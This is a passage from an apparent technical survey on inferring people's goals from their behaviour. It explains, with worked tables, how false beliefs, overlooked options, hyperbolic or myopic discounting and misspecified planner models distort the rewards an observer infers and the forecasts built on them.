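Nobody can check the inferred beliefs directly, so Reddy and colleagues take the success of the assistance as evidence that the inferences were accurate. But the assisted craft moved 30 per cent more slowly on average, and a slower craft is easier to land whatever the player believes. A player who knew the game's real speed but couldn't react in time would also play as if the game were slower. Similarly, Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because it takes less effort. The inferred dynamics may still predict such a player's next key press, but they would mislead an observer into expecting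 the player to do better after reading an accurate description of the physics.

### Options the agent did not consider

Baker and colleagues assume that the agent registers everything in its line of sight, which the peanut shopper did not do. In Freedman and colleagues' lava grids, a simulated person always picks the best route on their own list of options, and a robot interprets the choice using a different list. Regret here is the reward the robot loses compared with a robot that had the correct list, so negative regret means that having the wrong list helped.

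The results depended on whether the person's list included the best of all the routes on the two lists, and on how the lists overlapped. Freedman and colleagues generated 24 random cases for each combination.

| Was the best route on the person's list? | Robot's list compared with the person's | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Lacks some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Includes them all, plus others | −0.04 |
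| Yes | Lacks some and adds others | −0.001 |
| No | Includes them all, plus others | 0.23 |
| No | Lacks some and adds others | 2.06 |

The figures are near zero because swapping the two lists turns a loss into an equal gain when the person would make the same choice from either list. In those cases, the average regret is exactly zero as long as the robot is equally likely to err in either direction. However, a robot whose list is too short tends to be overconfident, and one whose list is too long tends to be underconfident.

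The worst single case had a regret of 24.7 and came from the combination in the last row. Such a case can arise when a person knows only two routes, both long and through lava, and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list includes that route but not the worse one, along with several short, safe routes that the person never thought of. The chosen route is the longest and most lava-covered on the robot's list, so the robot infers that the person likes long walks and lava.

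This complete reversal can't happen if the robot's list contains everything on the person's list and the person had at least two options of differing value, because the robot's list then includes something worse than what the person chose. When the person's list lacked the best route, the largest regret with such a robot list was 1.6. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest giving the robot a list that is too long rather than one that is too short.

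A long list can also mislead the robot, as a fifth grid shows. The simulated person considers only routes that end at the square marked "goal", as people naturally might. The robot treats the goal as one source of reward among others, and its list includes a route that avoids the lava and never reaches the goal. The person's best route to the goal crosses lava, so the robot misjudges how much they mind it, with a regret of 0.67. The random lists in the other experiments were not modelled on human oversights, so the averages in the table are weak evidence of how often real people would mislead a robot this badly.

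### What behaviour leaves open even when the agent is optimal

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an observer may be unable to predict what an agent will do once its environment changes, even if the agent plans perfectly, has a reward the observer can measure, and knows exactly what each of its decisions leads to in its usual environment. The agent's choice depends on its world model, its picture of what causes what, and several world models can fit everything the observer has seen while leading to different decisions in the new environment.

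The observer can still sometimes rule out a decision. To test one, the observer compares it with a rival and assumes that, wherever the data contain no evidence about the new environment, the tested decision would turn out perfectly and the rival would fail. If the rival still comes out ahead, the agent will not take the tested decision, whichever world model it has. If no rival comes out ahead, then for each rival there is a world model that fits the data and makes the tested decision the better of the two.

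Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that prescribes treatment A or B with the goal of helping as many patients as possible recover. Blood pressure also affects recovery. Suppose there are five equally common types of patient.

| Type | Blood pressure | Recovers with A | Recovers with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | healthy | no | yes |
| 2 | poor | no | yes |
| 3 | poor | yes | no |
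| 4 | healthy | yes | yes |
| 5 | poor | no | no |

Treatment B cures 60 per cent of patients and treatment A cures 40 per cent, so the system prescribes B. A hospital wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone healthy blood pressure. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, but nobody has seen how types 2, 3 and 5 respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is healthy.

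The system may believe that, with healthy blood pressure, B would cure types 3 and 5 and A would cure none of the three. It would then expect B to cure 80 per cent of all patients and A 20 per cent, so it would keep prescribing B. Or it may believe that A would cure all three types and B none of them. It would then expect A to cure 80 per cent and B 40 per cent, so it would switch to A. Both sets of beliefs fit the table exactly, so watching the system in its original hospital can't show which it holds.

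Types 1 and 4 give B an advantage of 20 percentage points. The other three types make up 60 per cent of patients, so they can shift the balance by up to 60 points either way. B could therefore be anywhere from 40 points worse than A to 80 points better, and the observer can't rule out either treatment as the better one.

The outcome depends on how much of the new environment the agent has already encountered. If more than two thirds of the original patients had had healthy blood pressure, with the same cure rates among them, B's advantage in that group would have outweighed any possible results among the remaining patients, and the observer could have ruled out A.

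Bellot and colleagues also calculate what happens when the observer knows less. In the next table, the observer can rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's smallest possible advantage over it is above zero.

| What the observer can assume | Smallest possible advantage of B over A | Smallest possible advantage of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| The system's beliefs match the data exactly | −0.40 | −0.80 |
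| Its beliefs differ from the data by up to 0.1 in total | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues its own idea of recovery, which holds in at least 90% of recorded recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| 90% of the new patients have healthy blood pressure, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure has changed, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

The last row holds for any agent and any data. If the agent knows only that some part of its environment has changed, the observer can't rule out any decision, no matter how long they have watched.

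These limits are worst cases, which give a far-fetched world model as much weight as a plausible one. An observer who assigns probabilities to the agent's possible beliefs, as Baker and colleagues do, can still make a forecast. As with the boxes, though, the forecast will depend largely on those initial probabilities. To do better, the observer needs other evidence. Bellot and colleagues show that the range narrows when the observer has seen the agent in several environments or knows something about which variables influence which. Researchers can also try to read a language model's beliefs from its internal activity.

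An observer who can choose the agent's goals can learn much more about its beliefs. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that accept any goal from a large set, including goals with many sequential steps. The observer offers the agent a choice between two such goals and notes which one it pursues. A competent agent pursues the one it is more likely to achieve, so each choice is evidence of how probable the agent takes some event to be. With enough of these choices, the observer can reconstruct a model of the whole environment.

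The error in that model shrinks as the agent handles longer goals. If the agent performs optimally on all goals of up to 51 steps, the estimated probability of an event that happens half the time will be off by at most 0.1. This also limits how wrong such an agent's beliefs can be, because an agent with badly mistaken ideas about what its actions do can't reliably achieve long chains of goals.

The result assumes a fully visible environment that doesn't change, and it covers only agents that perform well, so it helps little with people as confused as the Lunar Lander players. It also depends on the agent looking ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent pursues only goals it can reach with its next action, its choices don't limit what it might believe about the world, even if they are all optimal.

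## Assuming stable preferences and a long planning horizon

In the examples so far, even badly informed agents stuck to their plans. The gold-lover who walked to the wrong box wanted gold throughout and planned all the way to the box. Standard planner models assume that agents have time-consistent preferences and a horizon long enough to include every reward that matters. Someone who sets an alarm for six and then switches it off at six to keep sleeping violates the first assumption, and a chess player who takes a pawn without seeing that this will lose a rook five moves later violates the second.

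### How a preference reverses as a reward comes near

Exponential discounting gives a reward d steps away the weight γ^d, where γ is the discount factor. Hyperbolic discounting gives it the weight 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how steeply value falls. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) explain in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that reinforcement learning uses the exponential form because it guarantees that the standard calculations converge, although evidence from psychology, economics and neuroscience suggests that people and animals discount hyperbolically.

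The exponential form reduces a reward's value by the same fraction at every step. The hyperbolic form with k = 1 reduces it by half over the first step but only about 8 per cent over the eleventh. Under hyperbolic discounting, a small extra wait therefore matters much more when a reward is close than when it is far away.

Suppose a walker values a doughnut at 6 and a meal at a café at 10. Her path leads to a fork one step from the doughnut shop and three steps from the café. With k = 1, her valuations change as she approaches the fork.

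| Steps to doughnut | Steps to café | Value of doughnut now | Value of café now | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | café |
| 3 | 5 | 1.50 | 1.67 | café |
| 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 | neither |
| 1 | 3 | 3.00 | 2.50 | doughnut |

An exponential discounter can't reverse its preference like this. The café is always two steps further away than the doughnut, so the comparison is between 6 and 10γ² at any distance. The agent prefers the café all the way along the path if γ is above about 0.77, and the doughnut if γ is lower.

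### What a consistent observer makes of it

An observer watching the walker at the fork assumes her preferences are consistent, using β = 1 and no discounting. At first, the observer thinks she is equally likely to value the doughnut at 6 and the café at 10, or the reverse. After she takes one doughnut, the observer's odds that she prefers doughnuts are e⁴ to 1, about 55 to 1.

Someone then asks her to order in advance, either a doughnut in ten steps' time or a café meal in twelve. The observer gives the doughnut a probability of 0.96, but she orders the café meal. Watching her at the fork for another month would only make the observer more confident in the wrong forecast. An observer who had seen only her advance orders would make the opposite mistake and expect her to walk past the doughnut shop.

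Letting the observer estimate γ as well doesn't help. The observer can then explain the doughnut by either taste or impatience, but each explanation applies at every distance, so neither can lead the observer to expect the café.

An observer might instead suppose that her tastes change. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies changing goals and notes that most methods assume a fixed reward function, partly because a changing one makes the inference ambiguous at every time step. One remedy it proposes is to prefer the explanation with the fewest switches. A single switch from café to doughnut would explain one walk. But if she sets out for the café every morning and always ends up with a doughnut, her tastes would have to switch back every night, whereas a hyperbolic discounter would behave the same way with fixed tastes.

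Two other accounts leave her preferences consistent. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) describes a widely adopted theory in which a reward may disappear while the agent waits, at a constant but unknown rate. If the agent thinks it equally likely that there is no risk and that the risk is 50 per cent per step, the first step of waiting reduces the reward's expected value by a quarter, and the tenth reduces it by a tenth of one per cent. This agent would choose differently between new offers made at short and at long notice. It would have no reason to change its mind along the path, though, because if both meals were still available after eight steps, the risk would probably be low. Her reversal at the fork is therefore evidence against this account.

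The other account is harder to rule out. In the economic model in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026), the agent's patience varies at random from one date to the next, and the agent may overestimate how patient it will be. This agent shows the same basic behaviour as one biased towards the present. But its preferences are consistent, because it agrees at every date on how to rank its options given the patience it turns out to have.

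### Agents that foresee their reversals and agents that don't

Hyperbolic discounting determines what an agent wants at each moment, but a planner model must also specify what the agent expects to want later. A naive agent assumes its future self will weigh the options as it does now, while a sophisticated agent correctly predicts that its future self will weigh them differently.

Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with two walkers who have similar preferences. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café. The route passes close to a doughnut shop, and she goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer route that avoids the shop. An identical doughnut shop lies slightly nearer to the start, in another direction.

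Suppose Alice has the walker's valuations, and the near doughnut shop is nine steps from the start, the shop by the fork is ten, and the café is twelve by the short route. At the start she values the near shop at 0.60 and the café at 0.77, so she sets out for the café. At the fork she values the doughnut at 3.0 and the café at 2.5, so she takes the doughnut. She walks ten steps to get it, one more than if she had gone to the near shop.

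Beth knows that if she takes the short route she will end up with a doughnut, worth only 0.55 to her at the start. A fifteen-step detour to the café that doesn't pass the shop is worth 10/16, or 0.63, which beats the near shop's 0.60, so she takes the detour. If the detour takes sixteen steps, it is worth 0.59, and she goes straight to the near shop. Foresight can therefore lead to an earlier doughnut as well as to the café, so an observer can't recognise a sophisticated agent by its self-control alone.

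### Inferring the bias together with the goal

Evans and colleagues express both types in one pair of formulas, in which s is the state, a an action and d a delay:

P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(β EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + the expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

U is the utility, or reward before discounting, and EU is the total the agent expects after discounting. The next state is s′, and a′ is the action the agent thinks it will take there. A naive agent draws a′ from P(a′ | s′, d + 1), so it assumes its future self will discount rewards by their delay from the present. A sophisticated agent draws a′ from P(a′ | s′, 0), the distribution it will actually use when it reaches s′. Both types choose their actual actions with d = 0.

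When Alice is at the start and imagines the fork, she therefore still compares 0.55 with 0.77 and expects to walk on. Beth resets the delay to zero, so she compares 3.0 with 2.5 and expects to go into the shop.

The observer inverts this model with Bayes' rule. Each hypothesis specifies an agent's beliefs about the world, its utilities, its type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), its discount rate k and its noise level β. Evans and colleagues gave each component an independent, uniform prior over a limited range, wrote the agents as short computer programs, and used software to evaluate a grid of possible combinations. Each restaurant had one utility that arrived immediately and another that arrived a step later, so the model could represent food that is tempting up close but less rewarding overall.

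Given Alice's walk and her accurate beliefs, the model implies that either her choices were very noisy or she was naive. If she was naive, she must have preferred the café enough to set out for it, but not enough to resist the doughnut at the fork. In the numerical version, with the doughnut worth 6 and k = 1, the café has to be worth more than 7.8 for her to pass up the near shop and less than 12 for her to give in at the fork.

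Beth's walk implies a similar balance between utility and discount rate. If she had valued the café too little, she would have gone to the nearest doughnut shop, and if she had valued it a great deal, she could have safely taken the short route.

Beth's walk becomes ambiguous if the observer doesn't know what she believes. Evans and colleagues added a closed noodle shop to her route. She might have been avoiding temptation, or she might have been heading for noodles without knowing the shop was closed. The model linked her belief about the shop to her liking for noodles. If she strongly believed the shop was open, her walk was most plausible when she liked noodles a lot. If she didn't believe it was open, her liking for noodles didn't affect her walk, so the walk gave no evidence about it.

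In the last example, the same agent made three trips along Beth's route, choosing a doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café trip as noise, which made its forecasts of later choices vague.

A probability of 0.59 only slightly favours the café, and it depends on the observer's prior about noise. Evans and colleagues report that it rises as the prior gives less weight to very noisy agents. The example shows that an agent may not prefer the option it chooses most often, but three trips are too few to determine which option it prefers.

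### How people explained the same walks

Evans and colleagues tested the model by asking whether people drew similar conclusions, in three experiments.

| What people knew | Number of people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had accurate beliefs and had gone to the café twice before | 120, in two groups | People rated giving in to temptation (Alice) and avoiding it (Beth) as the best of four explanations |
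| Nothing about the agent's beliefs or past choices | 31 for Alice, 40 for Beth | The three most common types of explanation were also the model's top three, and temptation ranked below false beliefs and preferences |
| The agent's three trips | 50 | 54 per cent inferred a preference for the café |

The second experiment shows how much the first depended on background knowledge. When people had not seen Alice go to the café before, they tended to think that she didn't know about the nearer doughnut shop, or that she preferred the second one. The model made the same inferences because temptation explains her walk only for a narrow range of utilities, whereas ignorance of the nearer shop explains it for many, and Bayes' rule favours the explanation that needs less fine tuning.

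The third result is weaker than it looks, because an even split falls within its margin of error. Evans and colleagues report that margin as 7 percentage points, but for fifty single yes-or-no answers it would normally be about 14. The result does show that people didn't simply count the trips, since the count favoured doughnuts by two to one.

Alice and Beth, like Baker and colleagues' animated student, had no real preferences to check the answers against. Evans and colleagues list a better standard than human judgment and more realistic settings as priorities for further work.

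### An agent that sees only a few steps ahead

A myopic agent may have stable preferences but not plan far enough ahead. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) treat the simplest case as another discount function, which they call bounded planning. Rewards up to n steps away count in full, and later ones count for nothing.

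Suppose a prize worth 1 to an agent lies two steps to the left, a prize worth 10 lies six steps to the right, and taking either ends the round. If the agent sees only four steps ahead, it goes left because it can't see the prize on the right. An observer who assumes a long horizon, with β = 1 and no discounting, starts with even odds on which prize is worth 10 and which is worth 1. After the agent takes the left prize, the observer's odds that the agent prefers it are e⁹ to 1, or about 8,100 to 1.

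The forecast fails as soon as the larger prize comes within reach. The next table compares the agent with that observer and with a second observer, who knows the prizes' values and attributes the first choice to impatience, with γ = 0.5.

| Steps to small prize | Steps to large prize | What the agent does | Forecast from taste | Forecast from impatience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | takes the small prize | small | small |
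| 2 | 3 | takes the large prize | small | large |
| 0 | 4 | takes the large prize | small | small |
| 5 | 6 | has no preference | small | large |

The second observer does better, but no value of γ can fit both the first row and the third. The large prize is four steps further away than the small one in both rows, so an exponential discounter must make the same choice in each. But the agent becomes more patient as the prizes get closer, because the large one comes within its planning horizon. The walker at the fork changed in the opposite direction, becoming less patient.

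An observer who assumed hyperbolic instead of exponential discounting would do no better. However large k is, a prize of 10 six steps away is worth more than three times as much as a prize of 1 two steps away, so the observer could explain the first choice only as noise or by misjudging the agent's tastes. Correcting a planner model for one bias can leave it just as wrong about an agent with a different bias. The planner of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, which looks a little way ahead and replans as it goes, comes closer to describing this agent.

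### Why a good fit doesn't reveal the discount rate

An observer might try to infer how an agent discounts by testing several discount functions and keeping the one that fits best. Economists have studied this problem in dynamic discrete choice, a field that estimates people's preferences from sequences of decisions. Its standard model is mathematically almost the same as the Boltzmann one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, reports that researchers often simply assume a value for the discount factor.

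Choices alone rarely determine how much weight a person gives to the future. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. If this person smokes on 73 per cent of occasions, then at β = 1 smoking is worth 1 unit more than abstaining overall. If smoking also makes tomorrow worse by 4 units, the pleasure of smoking today must be 1 plus 4 times the weight the smoker gives to tomorrow.

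| Weight on tomorrow | Inferred pleasure of smoking | Predicted smoking now | Forecast if the harm doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.6 | 73% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 73% | 27% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 73% | 73% |

All three accounts fit the smoker's record perfectly, and they disagree completely about what will happen if smoking becomes more harmful.

Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025, text from 2020) prove the general version in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They use quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward now weight 1 and a reward t steps away weight bδ^t. The factor b, which is at most 1, represents the extra pull of the present. Once the observer has fixed the utility of one reference action, exactly one set of utilities reproduces the agent's choice probabilities for any b and δ the observer assumes. The proof works backwards from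 the last period, where the observer can infer utilities directly from choices because there is no future to discount. In each earlier period, the observer calculates what the future is worth under the assumed b and δ, and attributes the rest of the choice to present utility.

Rawat and Rust give an extreme case. If the observer sets the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it, the standard model fits the behaviour exactly, whatever the agent wants. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the related point that whenever the agent has some chance of taking every action, some reward function explains its behaviour, but that function may not be the agent's own if the planner model is wrong.

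To learn the discount factors, the observer needs to compare situations in which an action has the same immediate payoff but different later consequences. Abbring and colleagues show that two such comparisons usually narrow b and δ to a limited number of possible pairs, and to exactly one pair in a simple three-period model. But when they simulated that model, their estimates of the product bδ were precise, while their estimates of the individual factors were poor. The next step's reward always has weight bδ, so the observer can distinguish the two factors only when the agent's present choice depends on what it expects to do later. The method also requires the agent to be sophisticated, and it doesn't readily extend to someone like Alice.

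Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for preference reversals instead. In Richard Thaler's classic example, people who would take one apple today over two tomorrow tend to choose two apples in a year and a day over one in a year. For sophisticated agents, a willingness to restrict their own future options, for instance by locking savings away, is similar evidence. The walker's observer needed the same kind of data, since only the walker's choice at the fork and her advance order together show that she discounts hyperbolically.

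### What stays hidden when the observer knows the discount function

Skalse and Abate ask what an observer can recover in the best case, with unlimited data and exact knowledge of how the agent discounts. They start from the known result that only exponential discounting is time-consistent. Under any other form of discounting, the best plan becomes ambiguous, which they illustrate with a gym example.

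Buying a membership gives a reward of −1, exercising gives −16 one step later, and the benefits give 30 a step after that. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which beats going home for 0. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. A naive agent buys the membership and then goes home, while a sophisticated agent never buys it. Skalse and Abate add a resolute agent, which sticks to the preferences it had at the start, so it buys the membership and exercises. All three agents have the same reward function and discount function but behave differently, so the observer also needs to know the agent's type.

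Skalse and Abate build a Boltzmann version of each type. For the naive and sophisticated versions, they prove that behaviour determines the reward function only up to changes that shift the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, as with ordinary Boltzmann agents. The consequences are worse for hyperbolic agents, because a change that doesn't affect their behaviour can alter what a patient agent with the same goals would do.

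For example, an agent can do something now or wait until the next step, and it waits 73 per cent of the time. With k = 1 and β = 1, two very different explanations fit this behaviour.

| | Worth if done now | Worth if done next step | Value now of waiting | Advantage of waiting | Best choice without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A treat that improves with time | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 | wait |
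| A chore that gets worse with time | −3 | −4 | −2 | 1 | do it now |

Both options are worth 5 less in the second story than in the first, so the agent behaves the same way in both. An assistant might want to do what the agent would choose if it gave every moment equal weight. The assistant would then have to wait in one story and act at once in the other, but it could not tell which story was true by watching the agent make this choice, however many times it watched.

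Skalse and Abate prove that the problem is general. Suppose an observer sees an agent act under one discount function and wants to know what it would do under another that gives a different weight to a reward one step away. For every reward function, there is another that produces the same observed behaviour but different behaviour under the second discount function. This holds in any environment of bounded length that has at least one state the agent can make itself more or less likely to reach, and nearly all environments of bounded length do. If the two discount functions agree on the first step but differ later, the problem still arises in some environments.

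The theorem proves that a misleading reward function exists but doesn't show how plausible it is. An observer who can see that the agent is facing a pile of washing-up will not mistake it for a treat. Much of what Evans and colleagues can infer similarly depends on assuming that only a few restaurants matter and that each is worth the same on every trip. Skalse and Abate leave for future work the case where the observer has the wrong discount function, as the walker's observer does at the fork.

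More varied observations can help. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that an observer can recover rewards up to a constant by watching an agent in two environments that work in sufficiently different ways. They also cite Yao and colleagues (2024), who showed that watching experts with different planning horizons reveals both the rewards and the discount factors. Changing the environment also distinguishes the treat from the chore. If waiting takes two steps instead of one, the treat is worth 6/3 = 2 whether the agent takes it now or later, so the agent waits half the time. The discounted cost of the delayed chore falls to 4/3, and the agent puts it off 84 per cent of the time.

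## How wrong planner models become wrong forecasts, and how large the errors are

An observer with a wrong planner model can still predict an agent's familiar behaviour perfectly. The observer uses the model twice, first to infer the agent's goal and then to forecast behaviour from that goal. A mistake in the model distorts the inferred goal, but the same mistake also affects the forecast, and the two errors can cancel.

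Suppose a fisherman can fish in the harbour, where he always gets a small catch, or in open water, where he gets a big catch or nothing. A small catch is worth 7 to him and a big one 10. Open water yields a big catch on half of all days, but he believes it does so on 80 per cent. He therefore expects an average value of 8 from open water, and with β = 1 he goes there on 73 per cent of days.

The observer knows the real odds and what a small catch is worth to him, and assumes he knows the odds too. The observer can therefore explain why he goes out so often only by concluding that a big catch is worth 16 to him, since half of 16 is also 8. The table compares his behaviour with this observer's forecasts and those of a second observer, who knows that a big catch is worth 10 to him but also assumes he knows the odds.

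| The fisherman's choice | How often he goes for the big catch | Forecast if a big catch is worth 16 | Forecast if a big catch is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open water, or a harbour catch worth 7 | 73% | 73% | 12% |
| Open water, or a harbour catch worth 6 | 88% | 88% | 27% |
| A guaranteed big catch, or a day's wages worth 13 | 5% | 95% | 5% |

When the harbour catch shrinks, the errors still cancel, because nothing about open water has changed. They stop cancelling when someone guarantees the big catch, because his false belief no longer affects his choice, but the observer's inflated estimate of the catch's value still affects the forecast. The observer could not have foreseen this by watching him fish, for any number of days.

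Correcting only one of the errors makes the forecast for ordinary days worse. If an observer learns that a big catch is worth 10 but not that the fisherman misjudges the odds, they expect him in open water on only 12 per cent of ordinary days. If they learn about the misjudgement but still think a big catch is worth 16, they expect him there on more than 99 per cent.

In Laidlaw and Dragan's Overcooked experiment, the observer knew the players' goal, so a wrong planner model could cause errors only in the forecast of their behaviour. Most other studies of wrong planner models examine errors in the inferred goal.

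### Biases as changes to one equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much a wrong planner model harms the inference. They started from the Bellman equation, the standard formula for what a state is worth to an agent that plans perfectly:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′))

The sum is the Q-value of action a, where r is the immediate reward and P is the probability of each next state s′. The value of s is the Q-value of its best action. Repeating the calculation for all states until the values stop changing gives the best plan.

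Chan and colleagues simulated people with different biases by changing one part of the equation at a time. Another parameter set the strength of each bias.

| Part changed | Bias | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Boltzmann noise | Chooses better actions more often, but not always |
| Probabilities | Illusion of control | Overestimates or underestimates how predictable outcomes are |
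| Probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates the chance of good or of bad outcomes |
| Reward | Prospect bias | Responds less than proportionally to large gains and losses, and may mind losses more |
| Sum of present and future reward | Extremal | Cares about the best moment, not the total |
| Discounting | Steep discounting | Gives later rewards too little weight |
| Discounting | Short planning horizon | Ignores rewards more than a set number of steps away |
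| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts the near future more steeply than the far future |

They then generated 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Each action led at random to one of two next states. Leaving any of three states gave a reward, and each of the three rewards could take four values, so there were 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. The simulated people acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps, and an observer used Bayes' rule to calculate the exact probability of each candidate.

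The measure of success was log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to the true reward function. Certainty about the truth scores 0. An observer who considers all 64 candidates equally likely scores ln 64, or 4.16. An observer who becomes confident in a false candidate and gives the true one a probability of 1 in 10,000 scores 9.2, so someone who draws the wrong conclusions from watching can do worse than someone who never watched.

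### When inference is worse than no inference

An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, whatever the person's actual bias, did far worse than one with the correct model, and sometimes worse than one who never updated the prior. The difference in performance between the wrong model and the correct one was much larger than the differences between correctly modelled biases.

Part of the damage in this comparison may come from the Boltzmann observer's fixed β. Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β to a biased person removed much of the harm, at least for some biases.

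In many cases, an observer that knew the type of bias but was wrong about its strength still did better than the Boltzmann observer. Chan and colleagues also tested observers that assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness. One assumed steep discounting when the person in fact ignored everything beyond a fixed horizon, and another made the opposite mistake. Both did better than the Boltzmann observer. In the earlier two-prize example, impatience was also the wrong explanation but gave better forecasts than taste.

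### Why a biased agent can reveal more

With the correct model, the observer sometimes learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. Given enough data, this happened for at least one strength of every bias except prospect bias.

In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a person moves around a five-by-five grid with two rewards and a dangerous hole. A rational person always goes round the hole to reach the larger reward, so an observer can't tell whether the smaller one is worth 1 or nothing. A person who looks only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth anything, so the observer can tell.

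The same effect appeared in a driving simulation with four candidate reward functions. The drivers planned a few steps ahead, and some reward settings gave more weight to speed. Chan and colleagues also used an inference method that produced a single best estimate of the reward. They measured how closely the estimate's direction matched that of the true reward (1 is a perfect match), and how well a car that planned with the estimate scored under the true reward.

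| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred to true reward | Score of a plan based on the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With four equally likely candidates, an observer who learns nothing has a log loss of 1.386. The drivers with the longest horizon therefore revealed almost nothing about their preferences. They merged between two other cars whatever their preferences, while drivers with shorter horizons left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed.

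The last two columns show that the error in the reward is a poor predictor of the error in behaviour. The similarity fell from 0.999 to 0.350, but the score fell only from 0.939 to 0.856, and the most accurate reward did not produce the best score.

Chan and colleagues also prove that the difference in information can be as large as possible. Suppose option A is always better than option B, by an amount that depends on the person's reward function. A rational person always takes A, which reveals nothing about the amount. A Boltzmann person takes A at a rate that depends on the amount, so an observer who knows β and watches for long enough can work out the amount.

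These results show that some biases can help inference, but not that people's actual biases do. Chan and colleagues compared a rational person with people who had each bias at its most informative strength. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. For the illusion of control, the best setting made people regard all possible outcomes as almost equally likely, which is the opposite of feeling in control. All the people were simulated, and inference improved only with an accurate model of their bias.

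### When small modelling errors stay small

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how error in the planner model affects error in the inferred reward. They measured the reward error as the squared distance between the parameters of the true and inferred reward functions, and the model's error as its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's behaviour. This divergence is the average, over the person's actions, of the logarithm of the ratio between each action's actual probability and the probability the model gave it. It is 0 if the model is exactly right.

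Their negative result applies to environments where actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. They prove that for any planner model, any set of recorded actions and any limit on the model's error, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by less than that limit in every state and for every reward function. The recorded actions are this person's most likely ones, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest squared difference between any two candidate rewards.

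The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions the observer recorded. If actions range from 0 to 1 and are about equally likely, a spike in probability density 100 times as high as its surroundings and 0.00001 wide contains only a thousandth of the total probability. The spike barely affects what the person does, but it greatly affects an inference from that exact action. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist, since someone who often turns the wheel by exactly 10 degrees should also sometimes turn it by 10.1.

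Their positive result rules out these spikes:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence of the model

The average covers only the states the person visits and only their true reward function, so the observer's mistakes about situations the person never reaches don't affect it.

The bound requires that a single reward function fits the person's behaviour best, and that the probability of each action, in both the person's behaviour and the model, is strongly log-concave in the reward. This roughly means that once an action becomes less likely as a reward rises, it can't become more likely again as the reward rises further. The constant c measures how sharply an action's probability responds to changes in the reward. If the person would behave almost the same way whatever they wanted, c is close to 0 and the bound is useless.

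Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for two biases. When the agent is wrong about how the world works, the bound is proportional to the largest error in its transition probabilities. When the observer is wrong about the agent's discount factor, the bound is proportional to the difference between the assumed and true factors. These bounds are too loose to indicate the size of real errors. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.9 and a true one of 0.8, the bound on the divergence is 20, yet a model that gives each action a probability of one half never has a divergence above ln 2, or 0.69. If both factors are close to 0.9, the bound falls below ln 2 only when they are within about 0.002 of each other.

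Simulations gave more encouraging results. On three grids with lava, and in versions of the Lunar Lander game, reward errors grew less than proportionally with the simulated agents' bias. Hong and colleagues then had ten people play Lunar Lander. The players tended to crash because they didn't allow for gravity, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate them. An observer inferred the position of the landing pad, using a mixture of near-optimal play and this imitation policy as its planner model. The error shrank as the imitation policy's share of the mixture grew. The test covered only one unknown number in one game, and the improved models included an imitation of the behaviour they had to explain.

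None of this limits the error of a forecast in a new environment, because some environments amplify small differences between the inferred reward and the true one, as Hong and colleagues point out. Suppose an observer with β = 1 overestimates the reward a walker gets from gravel by 0.1 per step. The walker has two equally good routes, only one of which has gravel, and takes each half the time. If the gravel route has one step of gravel, the observer predicts that the walker will take it with a probability of 52.5 per cent. If it has 50 steps, the prediction rises to 99.3 per cent, although the true probability is still 50 per cent.

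### Which deviations the standard models tolerate

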